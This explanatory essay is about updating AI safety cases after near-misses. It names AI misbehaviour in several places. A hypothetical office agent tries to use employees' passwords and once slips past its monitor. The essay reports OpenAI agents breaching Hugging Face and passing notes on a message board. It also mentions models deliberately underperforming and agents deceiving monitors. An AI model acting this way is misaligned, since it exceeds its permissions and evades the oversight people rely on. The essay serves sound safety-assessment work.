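For the upward step, the company can borrow a rule from Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases devised by Robin Bloomfield of the consultancy Adelard and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies it to an argument about AI-assisted cyberattacks. A claim is "unsupported" if investigators confirm a doubt about it, or can neither confirm nor dismiss the doubt, and "false" if they confirm that the claim is untrue. Every claim above an unsupported one, up to and including the top claim, then becomes unsupported too.

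If claim 1 is false, the office agent's top claim may still be true, for instance because missed attempts rarely do any damage. But the company's argument for the top claim needs all three claims. An argument with two independent lines of support for the same claim could lose one and still support that claim.

The sideways step is harder because the diagram of a safety case doesn't show it. The lines connect each claim to its support, but two claims can share a weakness without a line between them. In the cyberattack argument, the developer promises to detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the model off. Barrett and colleagues point out that the three tasks may depend on the same budget and the same team. If detection takes three weeks because the team is understaffed,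 the other two deadlines are also in doubt, even though neither was tested in the event.

Small doubts of this kind add up. The same piece of the argument has seven components, all of which must hold. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, a reader must be about 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If an event reduced confidence in three of the seven to 95%, the product would fall to about 83%. Multiplying assumes that the doubts are unrelated. If they share a cause, the combined figure is slightly higher, but a single event can undermine several claims at once.

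### What the investigation has to establish

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training safety cases have three parts: technical safeguards, operational guidelines, and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls the guidelines initial and expects them to change. Including investigations is a good idea because the developer must then account for what went wrong earlier before it can argue for continuing. The guidelines cover training runs, but an operator could apply the same principle to a deployed system.

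OpenAI had published its own investigation of the Hugging Face breach a month earlier. According to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the investigation reconstructs what the agents did, explains why the safeguards failed and describes how OpenAI is preventing a recurrence. Mowshowitz complains that it contains almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. The models' reasoning could help show whether they knew they were crossing a boundary, which bears on claims about how they behave. The employees' reasoning could show why the warnings in late May led to no action, which bears on claims about how the company responds.

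The investigation also has to record the conditions at the time, because without them an investigator could easily blame the wrong safeguard. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models in the breach were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure the full extent of their hacking ability. The breach therefore contradicts any claim that the isolation around the test would hold, but not claims about the safeguards that OpenAI had reduced.

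For the office agent, the investigators need to find out:

- whether the agent misunderstood its task or knew it was going outside it
- why the monitor let the login through, and whether it would do so again
- whether whatever defeated the monitor could also defeat another safeguard
- what the agent could have done with a working password

They may not have time to resolve every doubt before managers want the agent back. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking doubts by how much they would reduce confidence in the top claim, how badly they would damage the argument's logic, how likely they are to be correct and how much work they would take to resolve. On these criteria, the company should start by replaying the twelfth task through the monitor. This would take minutes, and a second miss would suggest that the monitor has a persistent blind spot.

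### Three kinds of defeater

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence, even if correct, does not establish the claim.

Suppose another company claims that its coding agent deletes customers' data without permission in fewer than 1 task in 1,000. Its evidence is 3,000 test tasks without a deletion.

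- **Rebutting:** live logs show nine unauthorised deletions in 1,000 tasks. The claim is almost certainly false, and the company has to change the agent or accept a weaker claim.
- **Undermining:** an engineer discovers that the test software recorded "no deletion" whenever a run crashed, and a third of the runs had crashed. The company really has 2,000 clean tests, which are too few to support the claim. It has to fix the software and run more.
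- **Undercutting:** the tests ran correctly, but they all used databases with plenty of free space. In live use, the agent deletes old data when it runs out of room. Repeating the same tests would not help, so the company has to design different ones.

Some assurance engineers use only two kinds of defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), for example, distinguishes only rebutting and undercutting defeaters. The three-way division is more useful after a near-miss because it separates problems that require rerunning a test from those that require designing a new one.

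The faulty software and the roomy databases are consistent with the claim, but the nine deletions show that it is false, which raises the question of why the agent passed its tests. The test results may have been wrong or irrelevant, or the company may have been lucky. If the investigators stop once they know that the claim is false, the company may keep using the same bad test to support other claims.

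### Doubts that remain

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed eliminative argumentation, a method built around defeaters, or reasons to doubt a safety case. In *Eliminative Induction*, they propose judging confidence in a safety case by how many of these doubts its writers have eliminated. Goodenough (2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt" in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*. By this standard, another 1,000 staged attempts of the kind the office agent's monitor has already stopped would add little confidence. A single well-designed set of attempts with borrowed passwords would add more, because it addresses a doubt that the earlier tests did not address.

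The method expresses confidence in a claim as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified. If the writers have identified four doubts and eliminated all four, the claim scores 4|4. A near-miss often reveals a doubt that nobody had listed, which changes the score to 4|5, though the earlier work still stands. The count is limited because it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a grave one and includes only the doubts that somebody thought of.

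Some branches of an eliminative argument end because nothing is left to doubt, as when a step is true by definition. Others end because the writers decided to assume that a point is fine, and these assumptions are a good place to look for claims the near-miss contradicts.

In Assurance 2.0, developers first write a positive argument for safety, and then they or others search for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set the goal of "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that the developers have considered possible objections so thoroughly that no new information should change the conclusion. They assess this by checking the logic, estimating probabilities, having critics challenge the case and examining the remaining risks. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which introduced the method, also provides for "countercases", which are arguments by critics against the system's safety.

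A near-miss that contradicts the case shows that the developers had not reached that goal. "Indefeasible" therefore seems a rather optimistic word for any argument about a deployed AI agent, though it still describes what to aim for.

Eliminative argumentation shows doubts that nobody has eliminated as a score below the maximum, while Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the risk from each one and explicitly accept it. The Assurance 2.0 requirement is more useful to a manager deciding whether to run the system, but Barrett and colleagues could not find a procedure in Assurance 2.0 for assessing the risk. They also leave open whether eliminating a doubt should only restore the confidence people had before it came up or raise it further.

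Both methods benefit from good records. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* recommends developing each doubt into a small argument that confirms or refutes it, and keeping that argument on file for later reviewers. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reasons for raising or dismissing each doubt and the assumptions behind that judgement. Suppose the office agent's designers had asked whether it might use somebody else's password, and dismissed the idea because "the agent has no access to passwords". If they had recorded this, the investigators could see that the assumption was wrong and look for other doubts that the designers dismissed for the same reason.

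The people who wrote the safety case may not be the best people to work out which of its claims an event contradicts, because they have a stake in the argument and may settle on the explanation that damages it least. Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing challengers, first from elsewhere in the organisation and then from outside. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. One participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers not having set out to confirm that the system was safe.

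### What a single event can refute

How much one event weakens a safety argument depends on the kind of argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for the safety of advanced AI into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond might be safe because the robber is a baby who can't walk (inability), is in jail (control) or is committed to obeying the law (trustworthiness). The owner might instead rely on a security manager's word that the diamond is safe (deference).

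An inability argument, like the one in the GovAI sketch, is the easiest to refute. It has to hold even without restrictions, so one demonstrated success disproves it. Clymer and colleagues note that it is easy to show that a model has a dangerous ability but hard to show that it lacks one. A model may do much better with a different prompt, or deliberately underperform in tests.

A near-miss can count as a success when judging what an agent is able to do. If its twelfth attempt to break into an employee's account failed only because the password had expired, the claim "the agent cannot break into an employee's account" would be very hard to defend, because the expiry had nothing to do with the agent's ability. The event refutes less if serious harm would have required several more difficult steps. It still shows that the agent can do the early steps, which reduces the margin of safety, the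 distance between what the agent has demonstrated and what would be dangerous.

Control arguments hold that the system cannot cause the outcome with the existing restrictions in place. They already assume that some models and users are trying their hardest to cause harm, so the 11 attempts that the monitor stopped don't contradict them. The attempt that the monitor missed does count against a control argument, but how much depends on the argument's wording. It refutes "the agent cannot get past the monitor" but is compatible with "the monitor stops 99% of attempts".

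The miss may also contradict a less visible assumption in control arguments, that the red team is about as good as the system at finding ways around the restrictions. If the agent found a way that the red team had missed, every other restriction that team tested is in some doubt. The doubt is greater if the agent got through by accident, since a determined attempt would presumably do better.

Trustworthiness arguments concern what the system would do if it had the chance to cause harm. A single violation refutes the claim that the agent never disobeys its rules, but not the claim that it rarely does, because a rate can only be judged against the amount of use. One attempt in 50,000 tasks would have been well within the limit in the office agent's claim 1.

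Clymer and colleagues doubt that anyone can show that every AI system in a large population will always behave well. They prefer arguments that tolerate individual failures as long as other systems contain them. Such an argument still holds if one agent misbehaves and the monitor stops it, but it is much weaker if agents and monitors tend to fail together. The two might make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data, the same malicious text might affect both, or the agent might have found a way to deceive the monitor. In the twelfth attempt, the agent and the monitor failed together. One such case could be chance, but the investigators should check each of these explanations before concluding that it was.

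A deference argument holds that a system is safe because an AI adviser has judged it safe. It depends on the claims that the adviser is at least as reliable as human decision-makers and that it gives its honest best judgement. One wrong answer refutes neither claim, because human experts make mistakes too. Evidence that the adviser deliberately misled people would refute the honesty claim, and all of its other judgements would lose their value as evidence.

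Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on deference to AI judgement last, once AI systems become too complex for people to assess. Anthropic already relies on it in part. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, so Anthropic's finding that its records held no further serious cybersecurity incidents depends on Claude's judgement of its own behaviour. If someone later found a serious incident among those transcripts, Anthropic would have to ask how many others Claude had missed.

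Most real safety cases combine several kinds of argument. In the office agent's safety case, claim 1 is about trustworthiness and claim 2 is about control. Claim 3 is also mostly about control, since it depends on what the agent has permission to access.

### Whether a safeguard or luck prevented the harm

The same harmless result can strengthen a safety case or leave a hole in it, depending on what prevented the harm.

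If the monitor stops an attempt, a credited safeguard has worked as claimed. This supports the case, because the company predicted it and the attempt arose in real use rather than in an arranged test. The support is modest, since a monitor that missed 5% of attempts, five times its limit, would still stop 11 in a row 57% of the time. The company should also check that the monitor acted for the right reason. If it had crashed and was blocking everything, the block is not evidence that it can recognise a bad action.

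Now suppose that the monitor misses the login, the password works, and the agent's permissions keep it from doing anything serious. One credited safeguard has failed and another has worked, which counts against claim 2 and for claim 3. The top claim may survive, since the company always expected the monitor to miss occasionally. But people tend to describe such events as proof that layered protection works, and forget that one layer failed.

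In the real sequence, the monitor failed and the password had expired. The safety case doesn't explain why there was no harm. The company has found a path from an ordinary task to an employee's account that none of its credited safeguards blocked, and it doesn't know how often an agent on that path would find a working password.

Luck can be hard to distinguish from an uncredited safeguard. If the IT department makes every password expire after 90 days, many of the passwords in old documents will no longer work, and that is not entirely luck. The company could count how many still work and add password expiry to its argument. Until it does, it should treat the expired password as luck.

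### The office agent's three claims

Suppose the company finishes searching its logs and finds no further attempts, so the total stays at 12. Claim 1 allows one attempt in 10,000 tasks, or five on average in 50,000. The Poisson distribution describes how often rare, unrelated events occur. If the average is five, the chance of exactly k attempts is

e⁻⁵ × 5ᵏ / k!

Adding this up for 12 or more attempts gives about 0.0055. So an agent exactly at its limit would make that many only about 0.5% of the time, and less often if its true rate were lower. This contradicts claim 1.

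The calculation treats the 12 attempts as unrelated. If eight of them came from one badly worded request that employees kept reusing, the company would have seen only five separate causes, and the total would be much less surprising. The transcripts should show whether this happened, and in this case the attempts came from unrelated tasks.

The company then has to explain why the agent made no attempts in 30,000 test tasks. Suppose test tasks and live tasks were equally likely to lead to an attempt. Of the 80,000 tasks, 50,000 were live, so each attempt had a 5 in 8 chance of occurring in a live task. The chance that all 12 did is (5/8)¹², or about 0.4%, so luck is a poor explanation. If the test records are correct, the test tasks probably gave the agent less reason to make an attempt than real work does, which is an undercutting defeater. Running another 30,000 of the same tasks would waste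 money because they would have the same flaw.

The event does not contradict claim 2, but it weakens the evidence for it. If the monitor misses exactly 1% of attempts, the chance that it misses at least one of 12 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, which is not unusual enough to reject the claim. However, the monitor has now faced 312 attempts, 300 staged and 12 live, and has missed one. If all 312 were equally hard to catch, the chance that the miss would be among the live ones was 12 in 312, or about 4%. This suggests, but does not prove, that the staged attempts were easier to catch. Under the Assurance 2.0 rule, claim 2 is unsupported until the investigators resolve that doubt.

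Although this missed attempt caused no harm, it doesn't support claim 3, that missed attempts are usually harmless. That claim rests on the agent's limited permissions, which the event didn't test. The event also weakens the reasoning behind the claim, because the experts assumed that the agent could do only what its own permissions allowed. With a working password, it would also have had the employee's permissions. The experts' estimate may still be right for other kinds of attempt, but they need to assess this kind separately.

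The top claim is now unsupported. How much the estimate of risk should rise is a separate calculation.

### When an event matches no claim

The tracing procedure assumes that the event relates to a claim in the safety case. With a very capable system, this may be false, because the developers may have drawn the system's boundary in the wrong place or missed a whole type of hazard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, makes a version of this objection in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. It argues that lists of worrying scenarios and their warning signs are bound to be incomplete, and that with frontier AI we should expect "not just the unexpected, but the unexpectable".

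OpenAI's agents set up a message board where they left notes for one another. A safety case that analysed each agent separately would have had no claim about such communication, so the first note would not have contradicted it. An investigator could, however, match the later break-in to a claim about network isolation.

Even so, the note contradicts the assumption from SCSC's example that the writers have identified every credible hazard. The individual claims may all be true, but together they no longer support the top claim. An investigator who finds no matching claim should therefore conclude that the top claim is unsupported. It would be dangerous to dismiss the event because the safety case doesn't mention it.

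The objection is stronger for repairs. The developers can add a claim about agents communicating, but they have also learned that their way of finding hazards missed an important one, and they can't tell how many others it missed. Barrett and colleagues face the same difficulty. Developers can promise to watch for new hazards after release, but it is hard to be confident in monitoring for something nobody has thought of, and equally hard to assess the risk that the monitoring will fail. They tentatively suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that the argument depends less on predicting each hazard.

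As a partial remedy, Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, which regulators would review alongside the developer's safety case. The idea comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had failed to deal with the hazard that destroyed it. Experts whose job is to look for hazards the safety case leaves out will probably find more of them than the people defending the design. But if a system can come up with plans that no person would think of, outside experts will miss those plans too.

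MIRI wants developers to estimate the total risk to society from an approach and halt it if the risk exceeds the expected benefits. This avoids relying on individual warning signs, but developers still have to allow for hazards that nobody has listed.

The objection is fairly weak for the office agent, which has a limited set of tools and accounts. In a week, a few people could list most of what it can reach, including any passwords left in old documents. Nobody can make a comparable list for a frontier model that writes and runs its own code. For such a model, an event that matches no claim should worry the developer more than one that contradicts a single claim, because adding the missing claim does little to show that no other claims are missing.

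## How far one event should change the estimated risk

The office agent's top claim now lacks support, but the company still doesn't know how dangerous the agent is. It has data on only 12 attempts, with one miss and no harm. Reasonable methods applied to these counts give estimates from 0.4 to nearly 10 serious harms a year, against a limit of 0.1. Most of that spread comes from which past evidence the company chooses to count before it applies any formula.

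### Bounds from the counts

The rule of three applies only when no events occur, but the reasoning behind it also works after an event. Suppose k events occur over some exposure, and λ (lambda) is the average number that the true rate would produce over the same exposure. The 95% upper bound is the λ at which k or fewer events would occur only 5% of the time. For rare, unrelated events, the Poisson distribution gives

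e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λᵏ/k!) = 0.05

With k = 0 this simplifies to e^(−λ) = 0.05, so λ is about 3, which is the rule of three again. With one event λ is 4.74, and with 12 events it is about 19.4. The company divides 19.4 by its 50,000 live tasks and gets a 95% upper bound of 3.9 attempts in 10,000 tasks, almost four times the limit in claim 1. This bound is deliberately cautious, and the best guess is the plain fraction, 12 in 50,000, or 2.4 in 10,000.

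The monitor has faced few live attempts and may miss a large share of them, so the company needs the binomial distribution, which doesn't assume that misses are rare. If the monitor faces n attempts and has a chance p of missing each one, the bound after a single miss is the p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The first term is the chance of no misses and the second is the chance of exactly one. If the company pools the 300 staged attempts with the 12 live ones, n is 312 and the bound is 1.5%. If it counts only the live attempts, n is 12 and the bound is 34%.

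The estimate of risk then becomes:

- 730,000 tasks × 3.9/10,000 = about 284 attempts a year
- staged and live attempts pooled: 284 × 1.5% × 1/10 = 0.43 serious harms a year
- live attempts only: 284 × 34% × 1/10 = 9.6 serious harms a year

The attempt rate and the miss rates are 95% upper bounds. The final 1 in 10 is still the experts' judgement from claim 3. Both totals are over the limit, so the safety case fails either way.

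The safety argument would have failed even without the near-miss. If the monitor had stopped all 12 attempts, the pooled bound on its miss rate would have been 3/312, just under 1%, and the estimated total would have been 0.27 harms a year. On the pooled figures, the high number of attempts raised the estimate from 0.073 to 0.27, and the miss raised it to 0.43. A company that investigated only the near-miss would overlook the high number of attempts, which contributed more to the increase.

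The figures of 0.43 and 9.6 serious harms each come from multiplying two 95% bounds. Each of those bounds can be too low up to 5% of the time, so both are guaranteed to hold only at least 90% of the time, and the product is not itself a 95% bound. In practice the product usually errs towards caution, because both rates would have to be near the top of their ranges at once. The company can check this on the live data by bounding missed attempts directly. It saw one missed attempt in 50,000 tasks, which gives a 95% upper bound of 4.74 in 50,000, or about 69 a year. If 1 in 10 does serious harm, the bound on serious harms is 6.9 a year rather than 9.6. This is a 95% bound only if the experts' estimate of 1 in 10 is right.

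### The choice of evidence matters more than the formula

Bayesian methods take a different route to a bound. They start from a prior, which is a probability distribution describing what someone believes about an unknown rate before seeing the data, and update it as the data come in. For a chance such as the monitor's miss rate p, the usual prior is a Beta distribution, whose height at each value of p is proportional to

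p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

and whose mean is α/(α + β). Updating it is simple: each miss adds 1 to α and each stopped attempt adds 1 to β.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) starts with a uniform prior (α = β = 1), under which every failure rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. It warns against carelessly using the plain fraction of failures in later calculations, because that fraction ignores the uncertainty from having few trials. For the monitor's live record, α becomes 2 and β becomes 12. The mean miss rate is then 2/14, or 14%, compared with a plain fraction of 8%, and there is a 5% probability that the miss rate is above 32%.

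A statistician might prefer the Jeffreys prior (α = β = 0.5), which gives a bound of 28% instead of the binomial formula's 34%. This lowers the bound by about a fifth, while adding the staged attempts cuts it by a factor of more than 20.

The company could give the staged attempts partial weight. For example, it could count each one as a tenth of a live attempt, since the testers' ideas only loosely resemble the agent's behaviour. The 300 staged attempts would then count as 30 live ones.

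| Evidence counted for the monitor | 95% bound on its miss rate | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|
| All 312 attempts, equally | 1.5% | 0.43 |
| Staged attempts at a tenth of their number | 11% | 3.1 |
| The 12 live attempts only | 34% | 9.6 |

The weight of a tenth is a judgement about how similar the two kinds of attempt are, and no formula can supply it. The investigators can improve that judgement by finding out why the monitor missed the login. If they find that the monitor cannot recognise a borrowed password at all, the relevant record is one attempt, which the monitor missed, and the bound is 100%.

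*On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (Paté-Cornell, 2004) describes a risk analysis of the space shuttle's heat-shield tiles that Paté-Cornell delivered to NASA in 1990. The analysis used poorly bonded tiles as the warning sign and put the risk of a tile-caused accident at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. NASA apparently thought this was too high and asked a contractor to redo the work. The contractor counted tiles lost in flight instead. The shuttle had lost only one in its first 68 flights, so the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, the estimate rose back to about 1 in 1,000.

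Paté-Cornell argues that the contractor picked an event too rare to support any statistics, whereas weak bonding showed the loss of strength before a tile fell off. She is defending her own study, but the argument is sound, because an estimate that triples after two events was not very reliable to begin with. For the office agent, the count of all attempts rests on more data, but the count of missed attempts is more relevant, so the company should track both.

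### When a near-miss lowers the estimate

The risk analysts Vicki Bier and Ali Mosleh argued in 1990 that a near-miss can lower the estimated risk as well as raise it. The accident rate is the rate of dangerous situations multiplied by the chance that each one becomes an accident. A near-miss raises the estimated rate of dangerous situations, because one occurred, but lowers the estimated chance that such a situation becomes an accident, because this one ended harmlessly.

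The direction of the total depends on which number was less certain beforehand. Suppose the evidence about the rate is worth a past events, and the evidence about the chance of a bad ending is worth m past events. Compared with the same period without a near-miss, one near-miss multiplies the rate by (a + 1)/a and the chance by m/(m + 1). (This assumes standard priors and treats the two numbers as unrelated.) The combined factor is

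(a + 1)/a × m/(m + 1)

which is above 1 when m is larger than a, and below 1 when a is larger than m.

Suppose cameras at a railway crossing have recorded 20 cars stuck on the line as a train approached, but the operator has lost the records of how those events ended. The operator has only a rough guess, worth two events, of how often a stuck car leads to a collision. The next near-miss multiplies the estimated risk by 21/20 × 2/3, or 0.70. At a newly built crossing, the operator may have seen only one stuck car but know from similar crossings, with evidence worth 20 events, how often one leads to a collision. The next near-miss there multiplies the estimate by 2 × 20/21, or 1.9.

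Avoiding harm in a near-miss is evidence of safety only if whatever prevented the harm will be there next time. If a driver trapped on a railway crossing gets out because the barrier has an emergency exit, that is evidence that the crossing's design helps prevent collisions. If the driver was spared because the train happened to be late, the estimated chance of a collision should hardly change.

The office agent's missed attempt is the same kind of case as the late train, so it gives no reason to lower the 1 in 10 in claim 3. Someone at the company may well propose lowering it anyway, since people tend to find near-misses reassuring. The error would be small here. If the experts' judgement carries as much weight as ten past cases, counting the attempt as one more harmless case would lower the estimate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 11. The error would grow if the company repeated it after every missed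 attempt.

### Precursor analysis in nuclear power

The nuclear industry has used numbers to analyse near-misses for longer than any other industry. It calls them precursors, meaning events that form part of a known sequence leading to an accident. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the work to 1978, when a review committee urged the agency to make more use of operating data. The programme began the next year, after the accident at Three Mile Island.

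Analysts estimate how likely the event was to lead to reactor core damage, given what had already gone wrong. They start from reports that plants must file by law. In recent years, about 100 to 200 reports a year have received a full review, and the first screening removes about 85%. For the rest, an analyst takes a computer model of the plant's possible accidents, sets the failed equipment to "failed", leaves everything else at its normal failure rate and recalculates the probability of core damage.

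The calculation depends on the type of event. If the event started an accident sequence, as a loss of outside power can, the result is the probability that core damage would have followed. If equipment was out of order but no accident sequence began, the result is the increase in the probability of core damage over the time the fault lasted. An event counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, although for events that start a sequence the threshold is higher at some plants, to exclude routine shutdowns. At 1 in 1,000 or more, the event is a "significant precursor" and is included in reports to Congress.

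The most recent significant precursor on the agency's July 2024 list happened at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. During an inspection in February 2002, the operator found cracked, leaking nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel. Corrosion around one nozzle had eaten a cavity through the lid's steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining to hold in the reactor's coolant over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The operator concluded that the crack in that nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

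Two more faults were discovered that autumn. Loose coatings and debris could have blocked the sump in the containment building, from which emergency pumps return spilled water to cool the core after a large leak. Debris could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Davis-Besse Cracking of Control Rod Drive Mechanism Nozzles* (2005) found that all three faults had existed together for at least a year and put the added chance of core damage over one year at 6 in 1,000.

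One sequence accounts for most of that figure:

- chance of a large leak during the year: 3%, against a normal 5 in a million
- chance that the sump then fails: 20%
- chance that the operators cannot recover it: 80%

These multiply to 0.0048. The same sequence would have come to less than 1 in a million with a sound lid, and about 1.5 in a million with the damaged lid and the much lower sump failure rate from earlier models. Neither fault alone makes that sequence look alarming. The agency's separate inspection process, which rates each of the operator's failings individually, gave the lid its highest severity rating and the pumps its second lowest.

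An AI operator can copy this part of the method fairly easily. When it grades a near-miss, it should look for other safeguards that were out of order at the time, including any the event never reached. If the office agent's permissions were too wide that month because of a botched update, the twelfth attempt was much closer to a disaster than it appears from the logs.

The estimate of 6 in 1,000 is less precise than it looks. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave no uncertainty range for it, because its methods for assessing the leak and the sump did not produce one. Instead, it reran the model under different assumptions. Changing only the assumptions about the sump moved the result from around 5 in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 10. The final analysis came out almost three years after the discovery, too late to help anyone decide whether to keep the reactor running. The agency has a separate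 process that produces a rough figure within days.

Under the original claims about the office agent, the chance that any one task causes serious harm is 1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 10 million. Once the agent has made an attempt and the monitor has missed it, only the last factor remains, so the chance is 1 in 10, not counting the expired password as a safeguard. If the experts decide that an employee's account makes serious harm more likely, the figure should be higher.

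Dividing an event's chance of serious harm by the exposure time gives a simple estimate of the rate of harm. One event in 25 days, with a 1 in 10 chance of serious harm, comes to about 1.5 expected serious harms a year. This is a best guess from a single event, not a bound, but it is about 15 times the limit.

Precursors can also test the assumption that safeguards fail independently. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) notes that if two failures tend to occur together, events involving both will be more common than a model of independent failures predicts. A monitor that missed 1% of attempts regardless of what the agent was doing would miss at least one of 12 about 11% of the time, but two or more only 0.6% of the time. With one miss, the company therefore has only weak evidence that the agent misbehaves where the monitor is weakest, but a second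 miss would have made that evidence strong.

The method requires a list of accident sequences. Nuclear engineers spent decades building theirs, and the National Academy of Engineering doubts that anyone can define precursors precisely for a young technology. A few sequences may be enough for the office agent. For a frontier model, an analyst would probably have to invent the sequence after the event and have little basis for estimating its probabilities.

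### Conservative Bayesian inference

The uniform prior gives the monitor only a 1% chance of having a miss rate below 1% before anyone has tested it, even though the prior looks neutral because it favours no miss rate over another. A company that spent a year designing the monitor would reject that as absurdly pessimistic, but it might be too optimistic for a component whose designers hadn't thought about safety. When data are scarce, the estimated risk depends heavily on assumptions like this, which the assessor may not have noticed making.

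Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others, requires much less of the prior. The early versions suited systems such as nuclear protection software, which has to get through its tests without failing at all. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the method to systems that occasionally fail, using driverless cars as the example. In their version the assessor states three numbers:

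- ε (epsilon), the failure rate that the engineers were aiming for
- θ (theta), the assessor's confidence before the test that they achieved it
- a floor, the lowest failure rate that is physically or technically credible

Infinitely many priors fit those three numbers. The method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the safety claim once the data are in. Zhao and colleagues proved that this worst prior puts all its weight on two failure rates. One of them, x, meets the engineers' goal and gets weight θ. The other, y, is too high to satisfy the claim and gets the remaining 1 − θ. After k failures in n trials, the confidence that the claim is true is at least

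θxᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / [θxᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − θ)yᵏ(1 − y)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

In their example, the claim is that a driverless car causes no more deaths per mile than US human drivers did in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. The engineers aimed for a rate 100 times lower. A classical calculation like the rule of three requires 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. Conservative inference requires only 69 million if the assessor was 90% confident beforehand that the engineers had met their goal, but 476 million if the assessor was 10% confident. So conservative inference is not always stricter than the other methods. Good evidence from design and verification reduces the number of miles required, provided that the assessor can use it to defend the 90% figure.

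One failure greatly increases the mileage needed to support a claim. For a stricter claim of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, the formula requires some 186 million miles if nobody dies and 3.9 billion if one person does. With a uniform prior, the requirement after one death is 1.15 billion miles.

This happens because a death can change which value of x is least favourable. With a clean record, it is the engineers' goal itself, since a better car would have been even more likely to stay clean. After a death, it can be the floor, because a nearly perfect car would almost never kill anyone. If the "good" possibility is such a car, a death is strong evidence for the "bad" one.

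The same thing happens to the office agent's monitor. Suppose its designers aimed for a miss rate of 0.1%, the company was 90% confident they had achieved it, and nobody would believe a rate below 0.01%. After the 300 staged attempts, confidence in claim 2 was at least 99.3%. After one miss in 312 pooled attempts, the guaranteed minimum falls to 67%. If only the live attempts are counted, that minimum is under 3%.

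The floor is the number with the least evidence behind it, but after a failure it can largely determine the result. If the company had set it at 0.001%, the pooled figure would be 17% instead of 67%. An assessor who uses this method after a near-miss should therefore show the result for several floors.

Zhao and colleagues show that the most conservative prior for one measure, such as confidence in a limit, differs from the most conservative prior for another, such as the average failure rate. Someone who uses one in place of the other will always err towards optimism. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) adds that whether a prior is conservative also depends on what the assessor observed, which beliefs are justified and which statistical model is in use. An operator therefore cannot choose a conservative prior at release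 and keep it, because a near-miss changes which prior is conservative.

### Confidence in the argument itself

All these calculations assume that the safety argument is sound, for example that serious harm requires both an attempt and a miss. Barrett and colleagues separate the probability stated in a claim from confidence in the claim, and compare this to weather forecasting. If a forecaster predicts sunshine, and records show that such forecasts are right 95% of the time, the 95% measures how reliable the forecasting is. Likewise, "at most 0.1 serious harms a year" is the forecast for the office agent, and the company also needs to know how often arguments like the one behind it turn out to be wrong.

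A developer can justify more confidence in a safety claim by making the claim weaker. For example, "The chance of damage above a stated amount is no more than 1%" is easier to believe than "The system poses no risk of cyberattack," which deserves little confidence.

For the seven-part cyberattack argument, in which each part needed 99.3% confidence, Barrett and colleagues also tried adding the doubts instead of multiplying the confidences. Seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%, nearly the same answer as multiplying gave. The advantage of adding is that it can't understate the total doubt, however the individual doubts are related.

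They are sceptical of the numbers. They suspect that 99.3% would be very hard to reach for any part that involves a judgement about the future, and harder still for a complete safety case, which has many more parts. Frontier AI also lacks standards like those for aircraft software and car electronics, which specify how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. They caution that they studied one fragment, in which every part had to hold and the doubts were unrelated. An argument with several independent lines of support might justify more confidence. They still recommend assessing confidence, because the process improves the safety case whether or not anyone believes the final figure.

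One proposal is to estimate the individual probabilities with a variation on the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. The variation replaces the experts with language models, which makes the exercise easy to repeat and leaves a record of the reasoning. But repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and similar models may agree because they make the same mistake.

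A low level of confidence can matter more than the risk estimate. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) considers a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. The overall chance is

P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if unsound) × P(unsound)

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is unsound, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in that case, the total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

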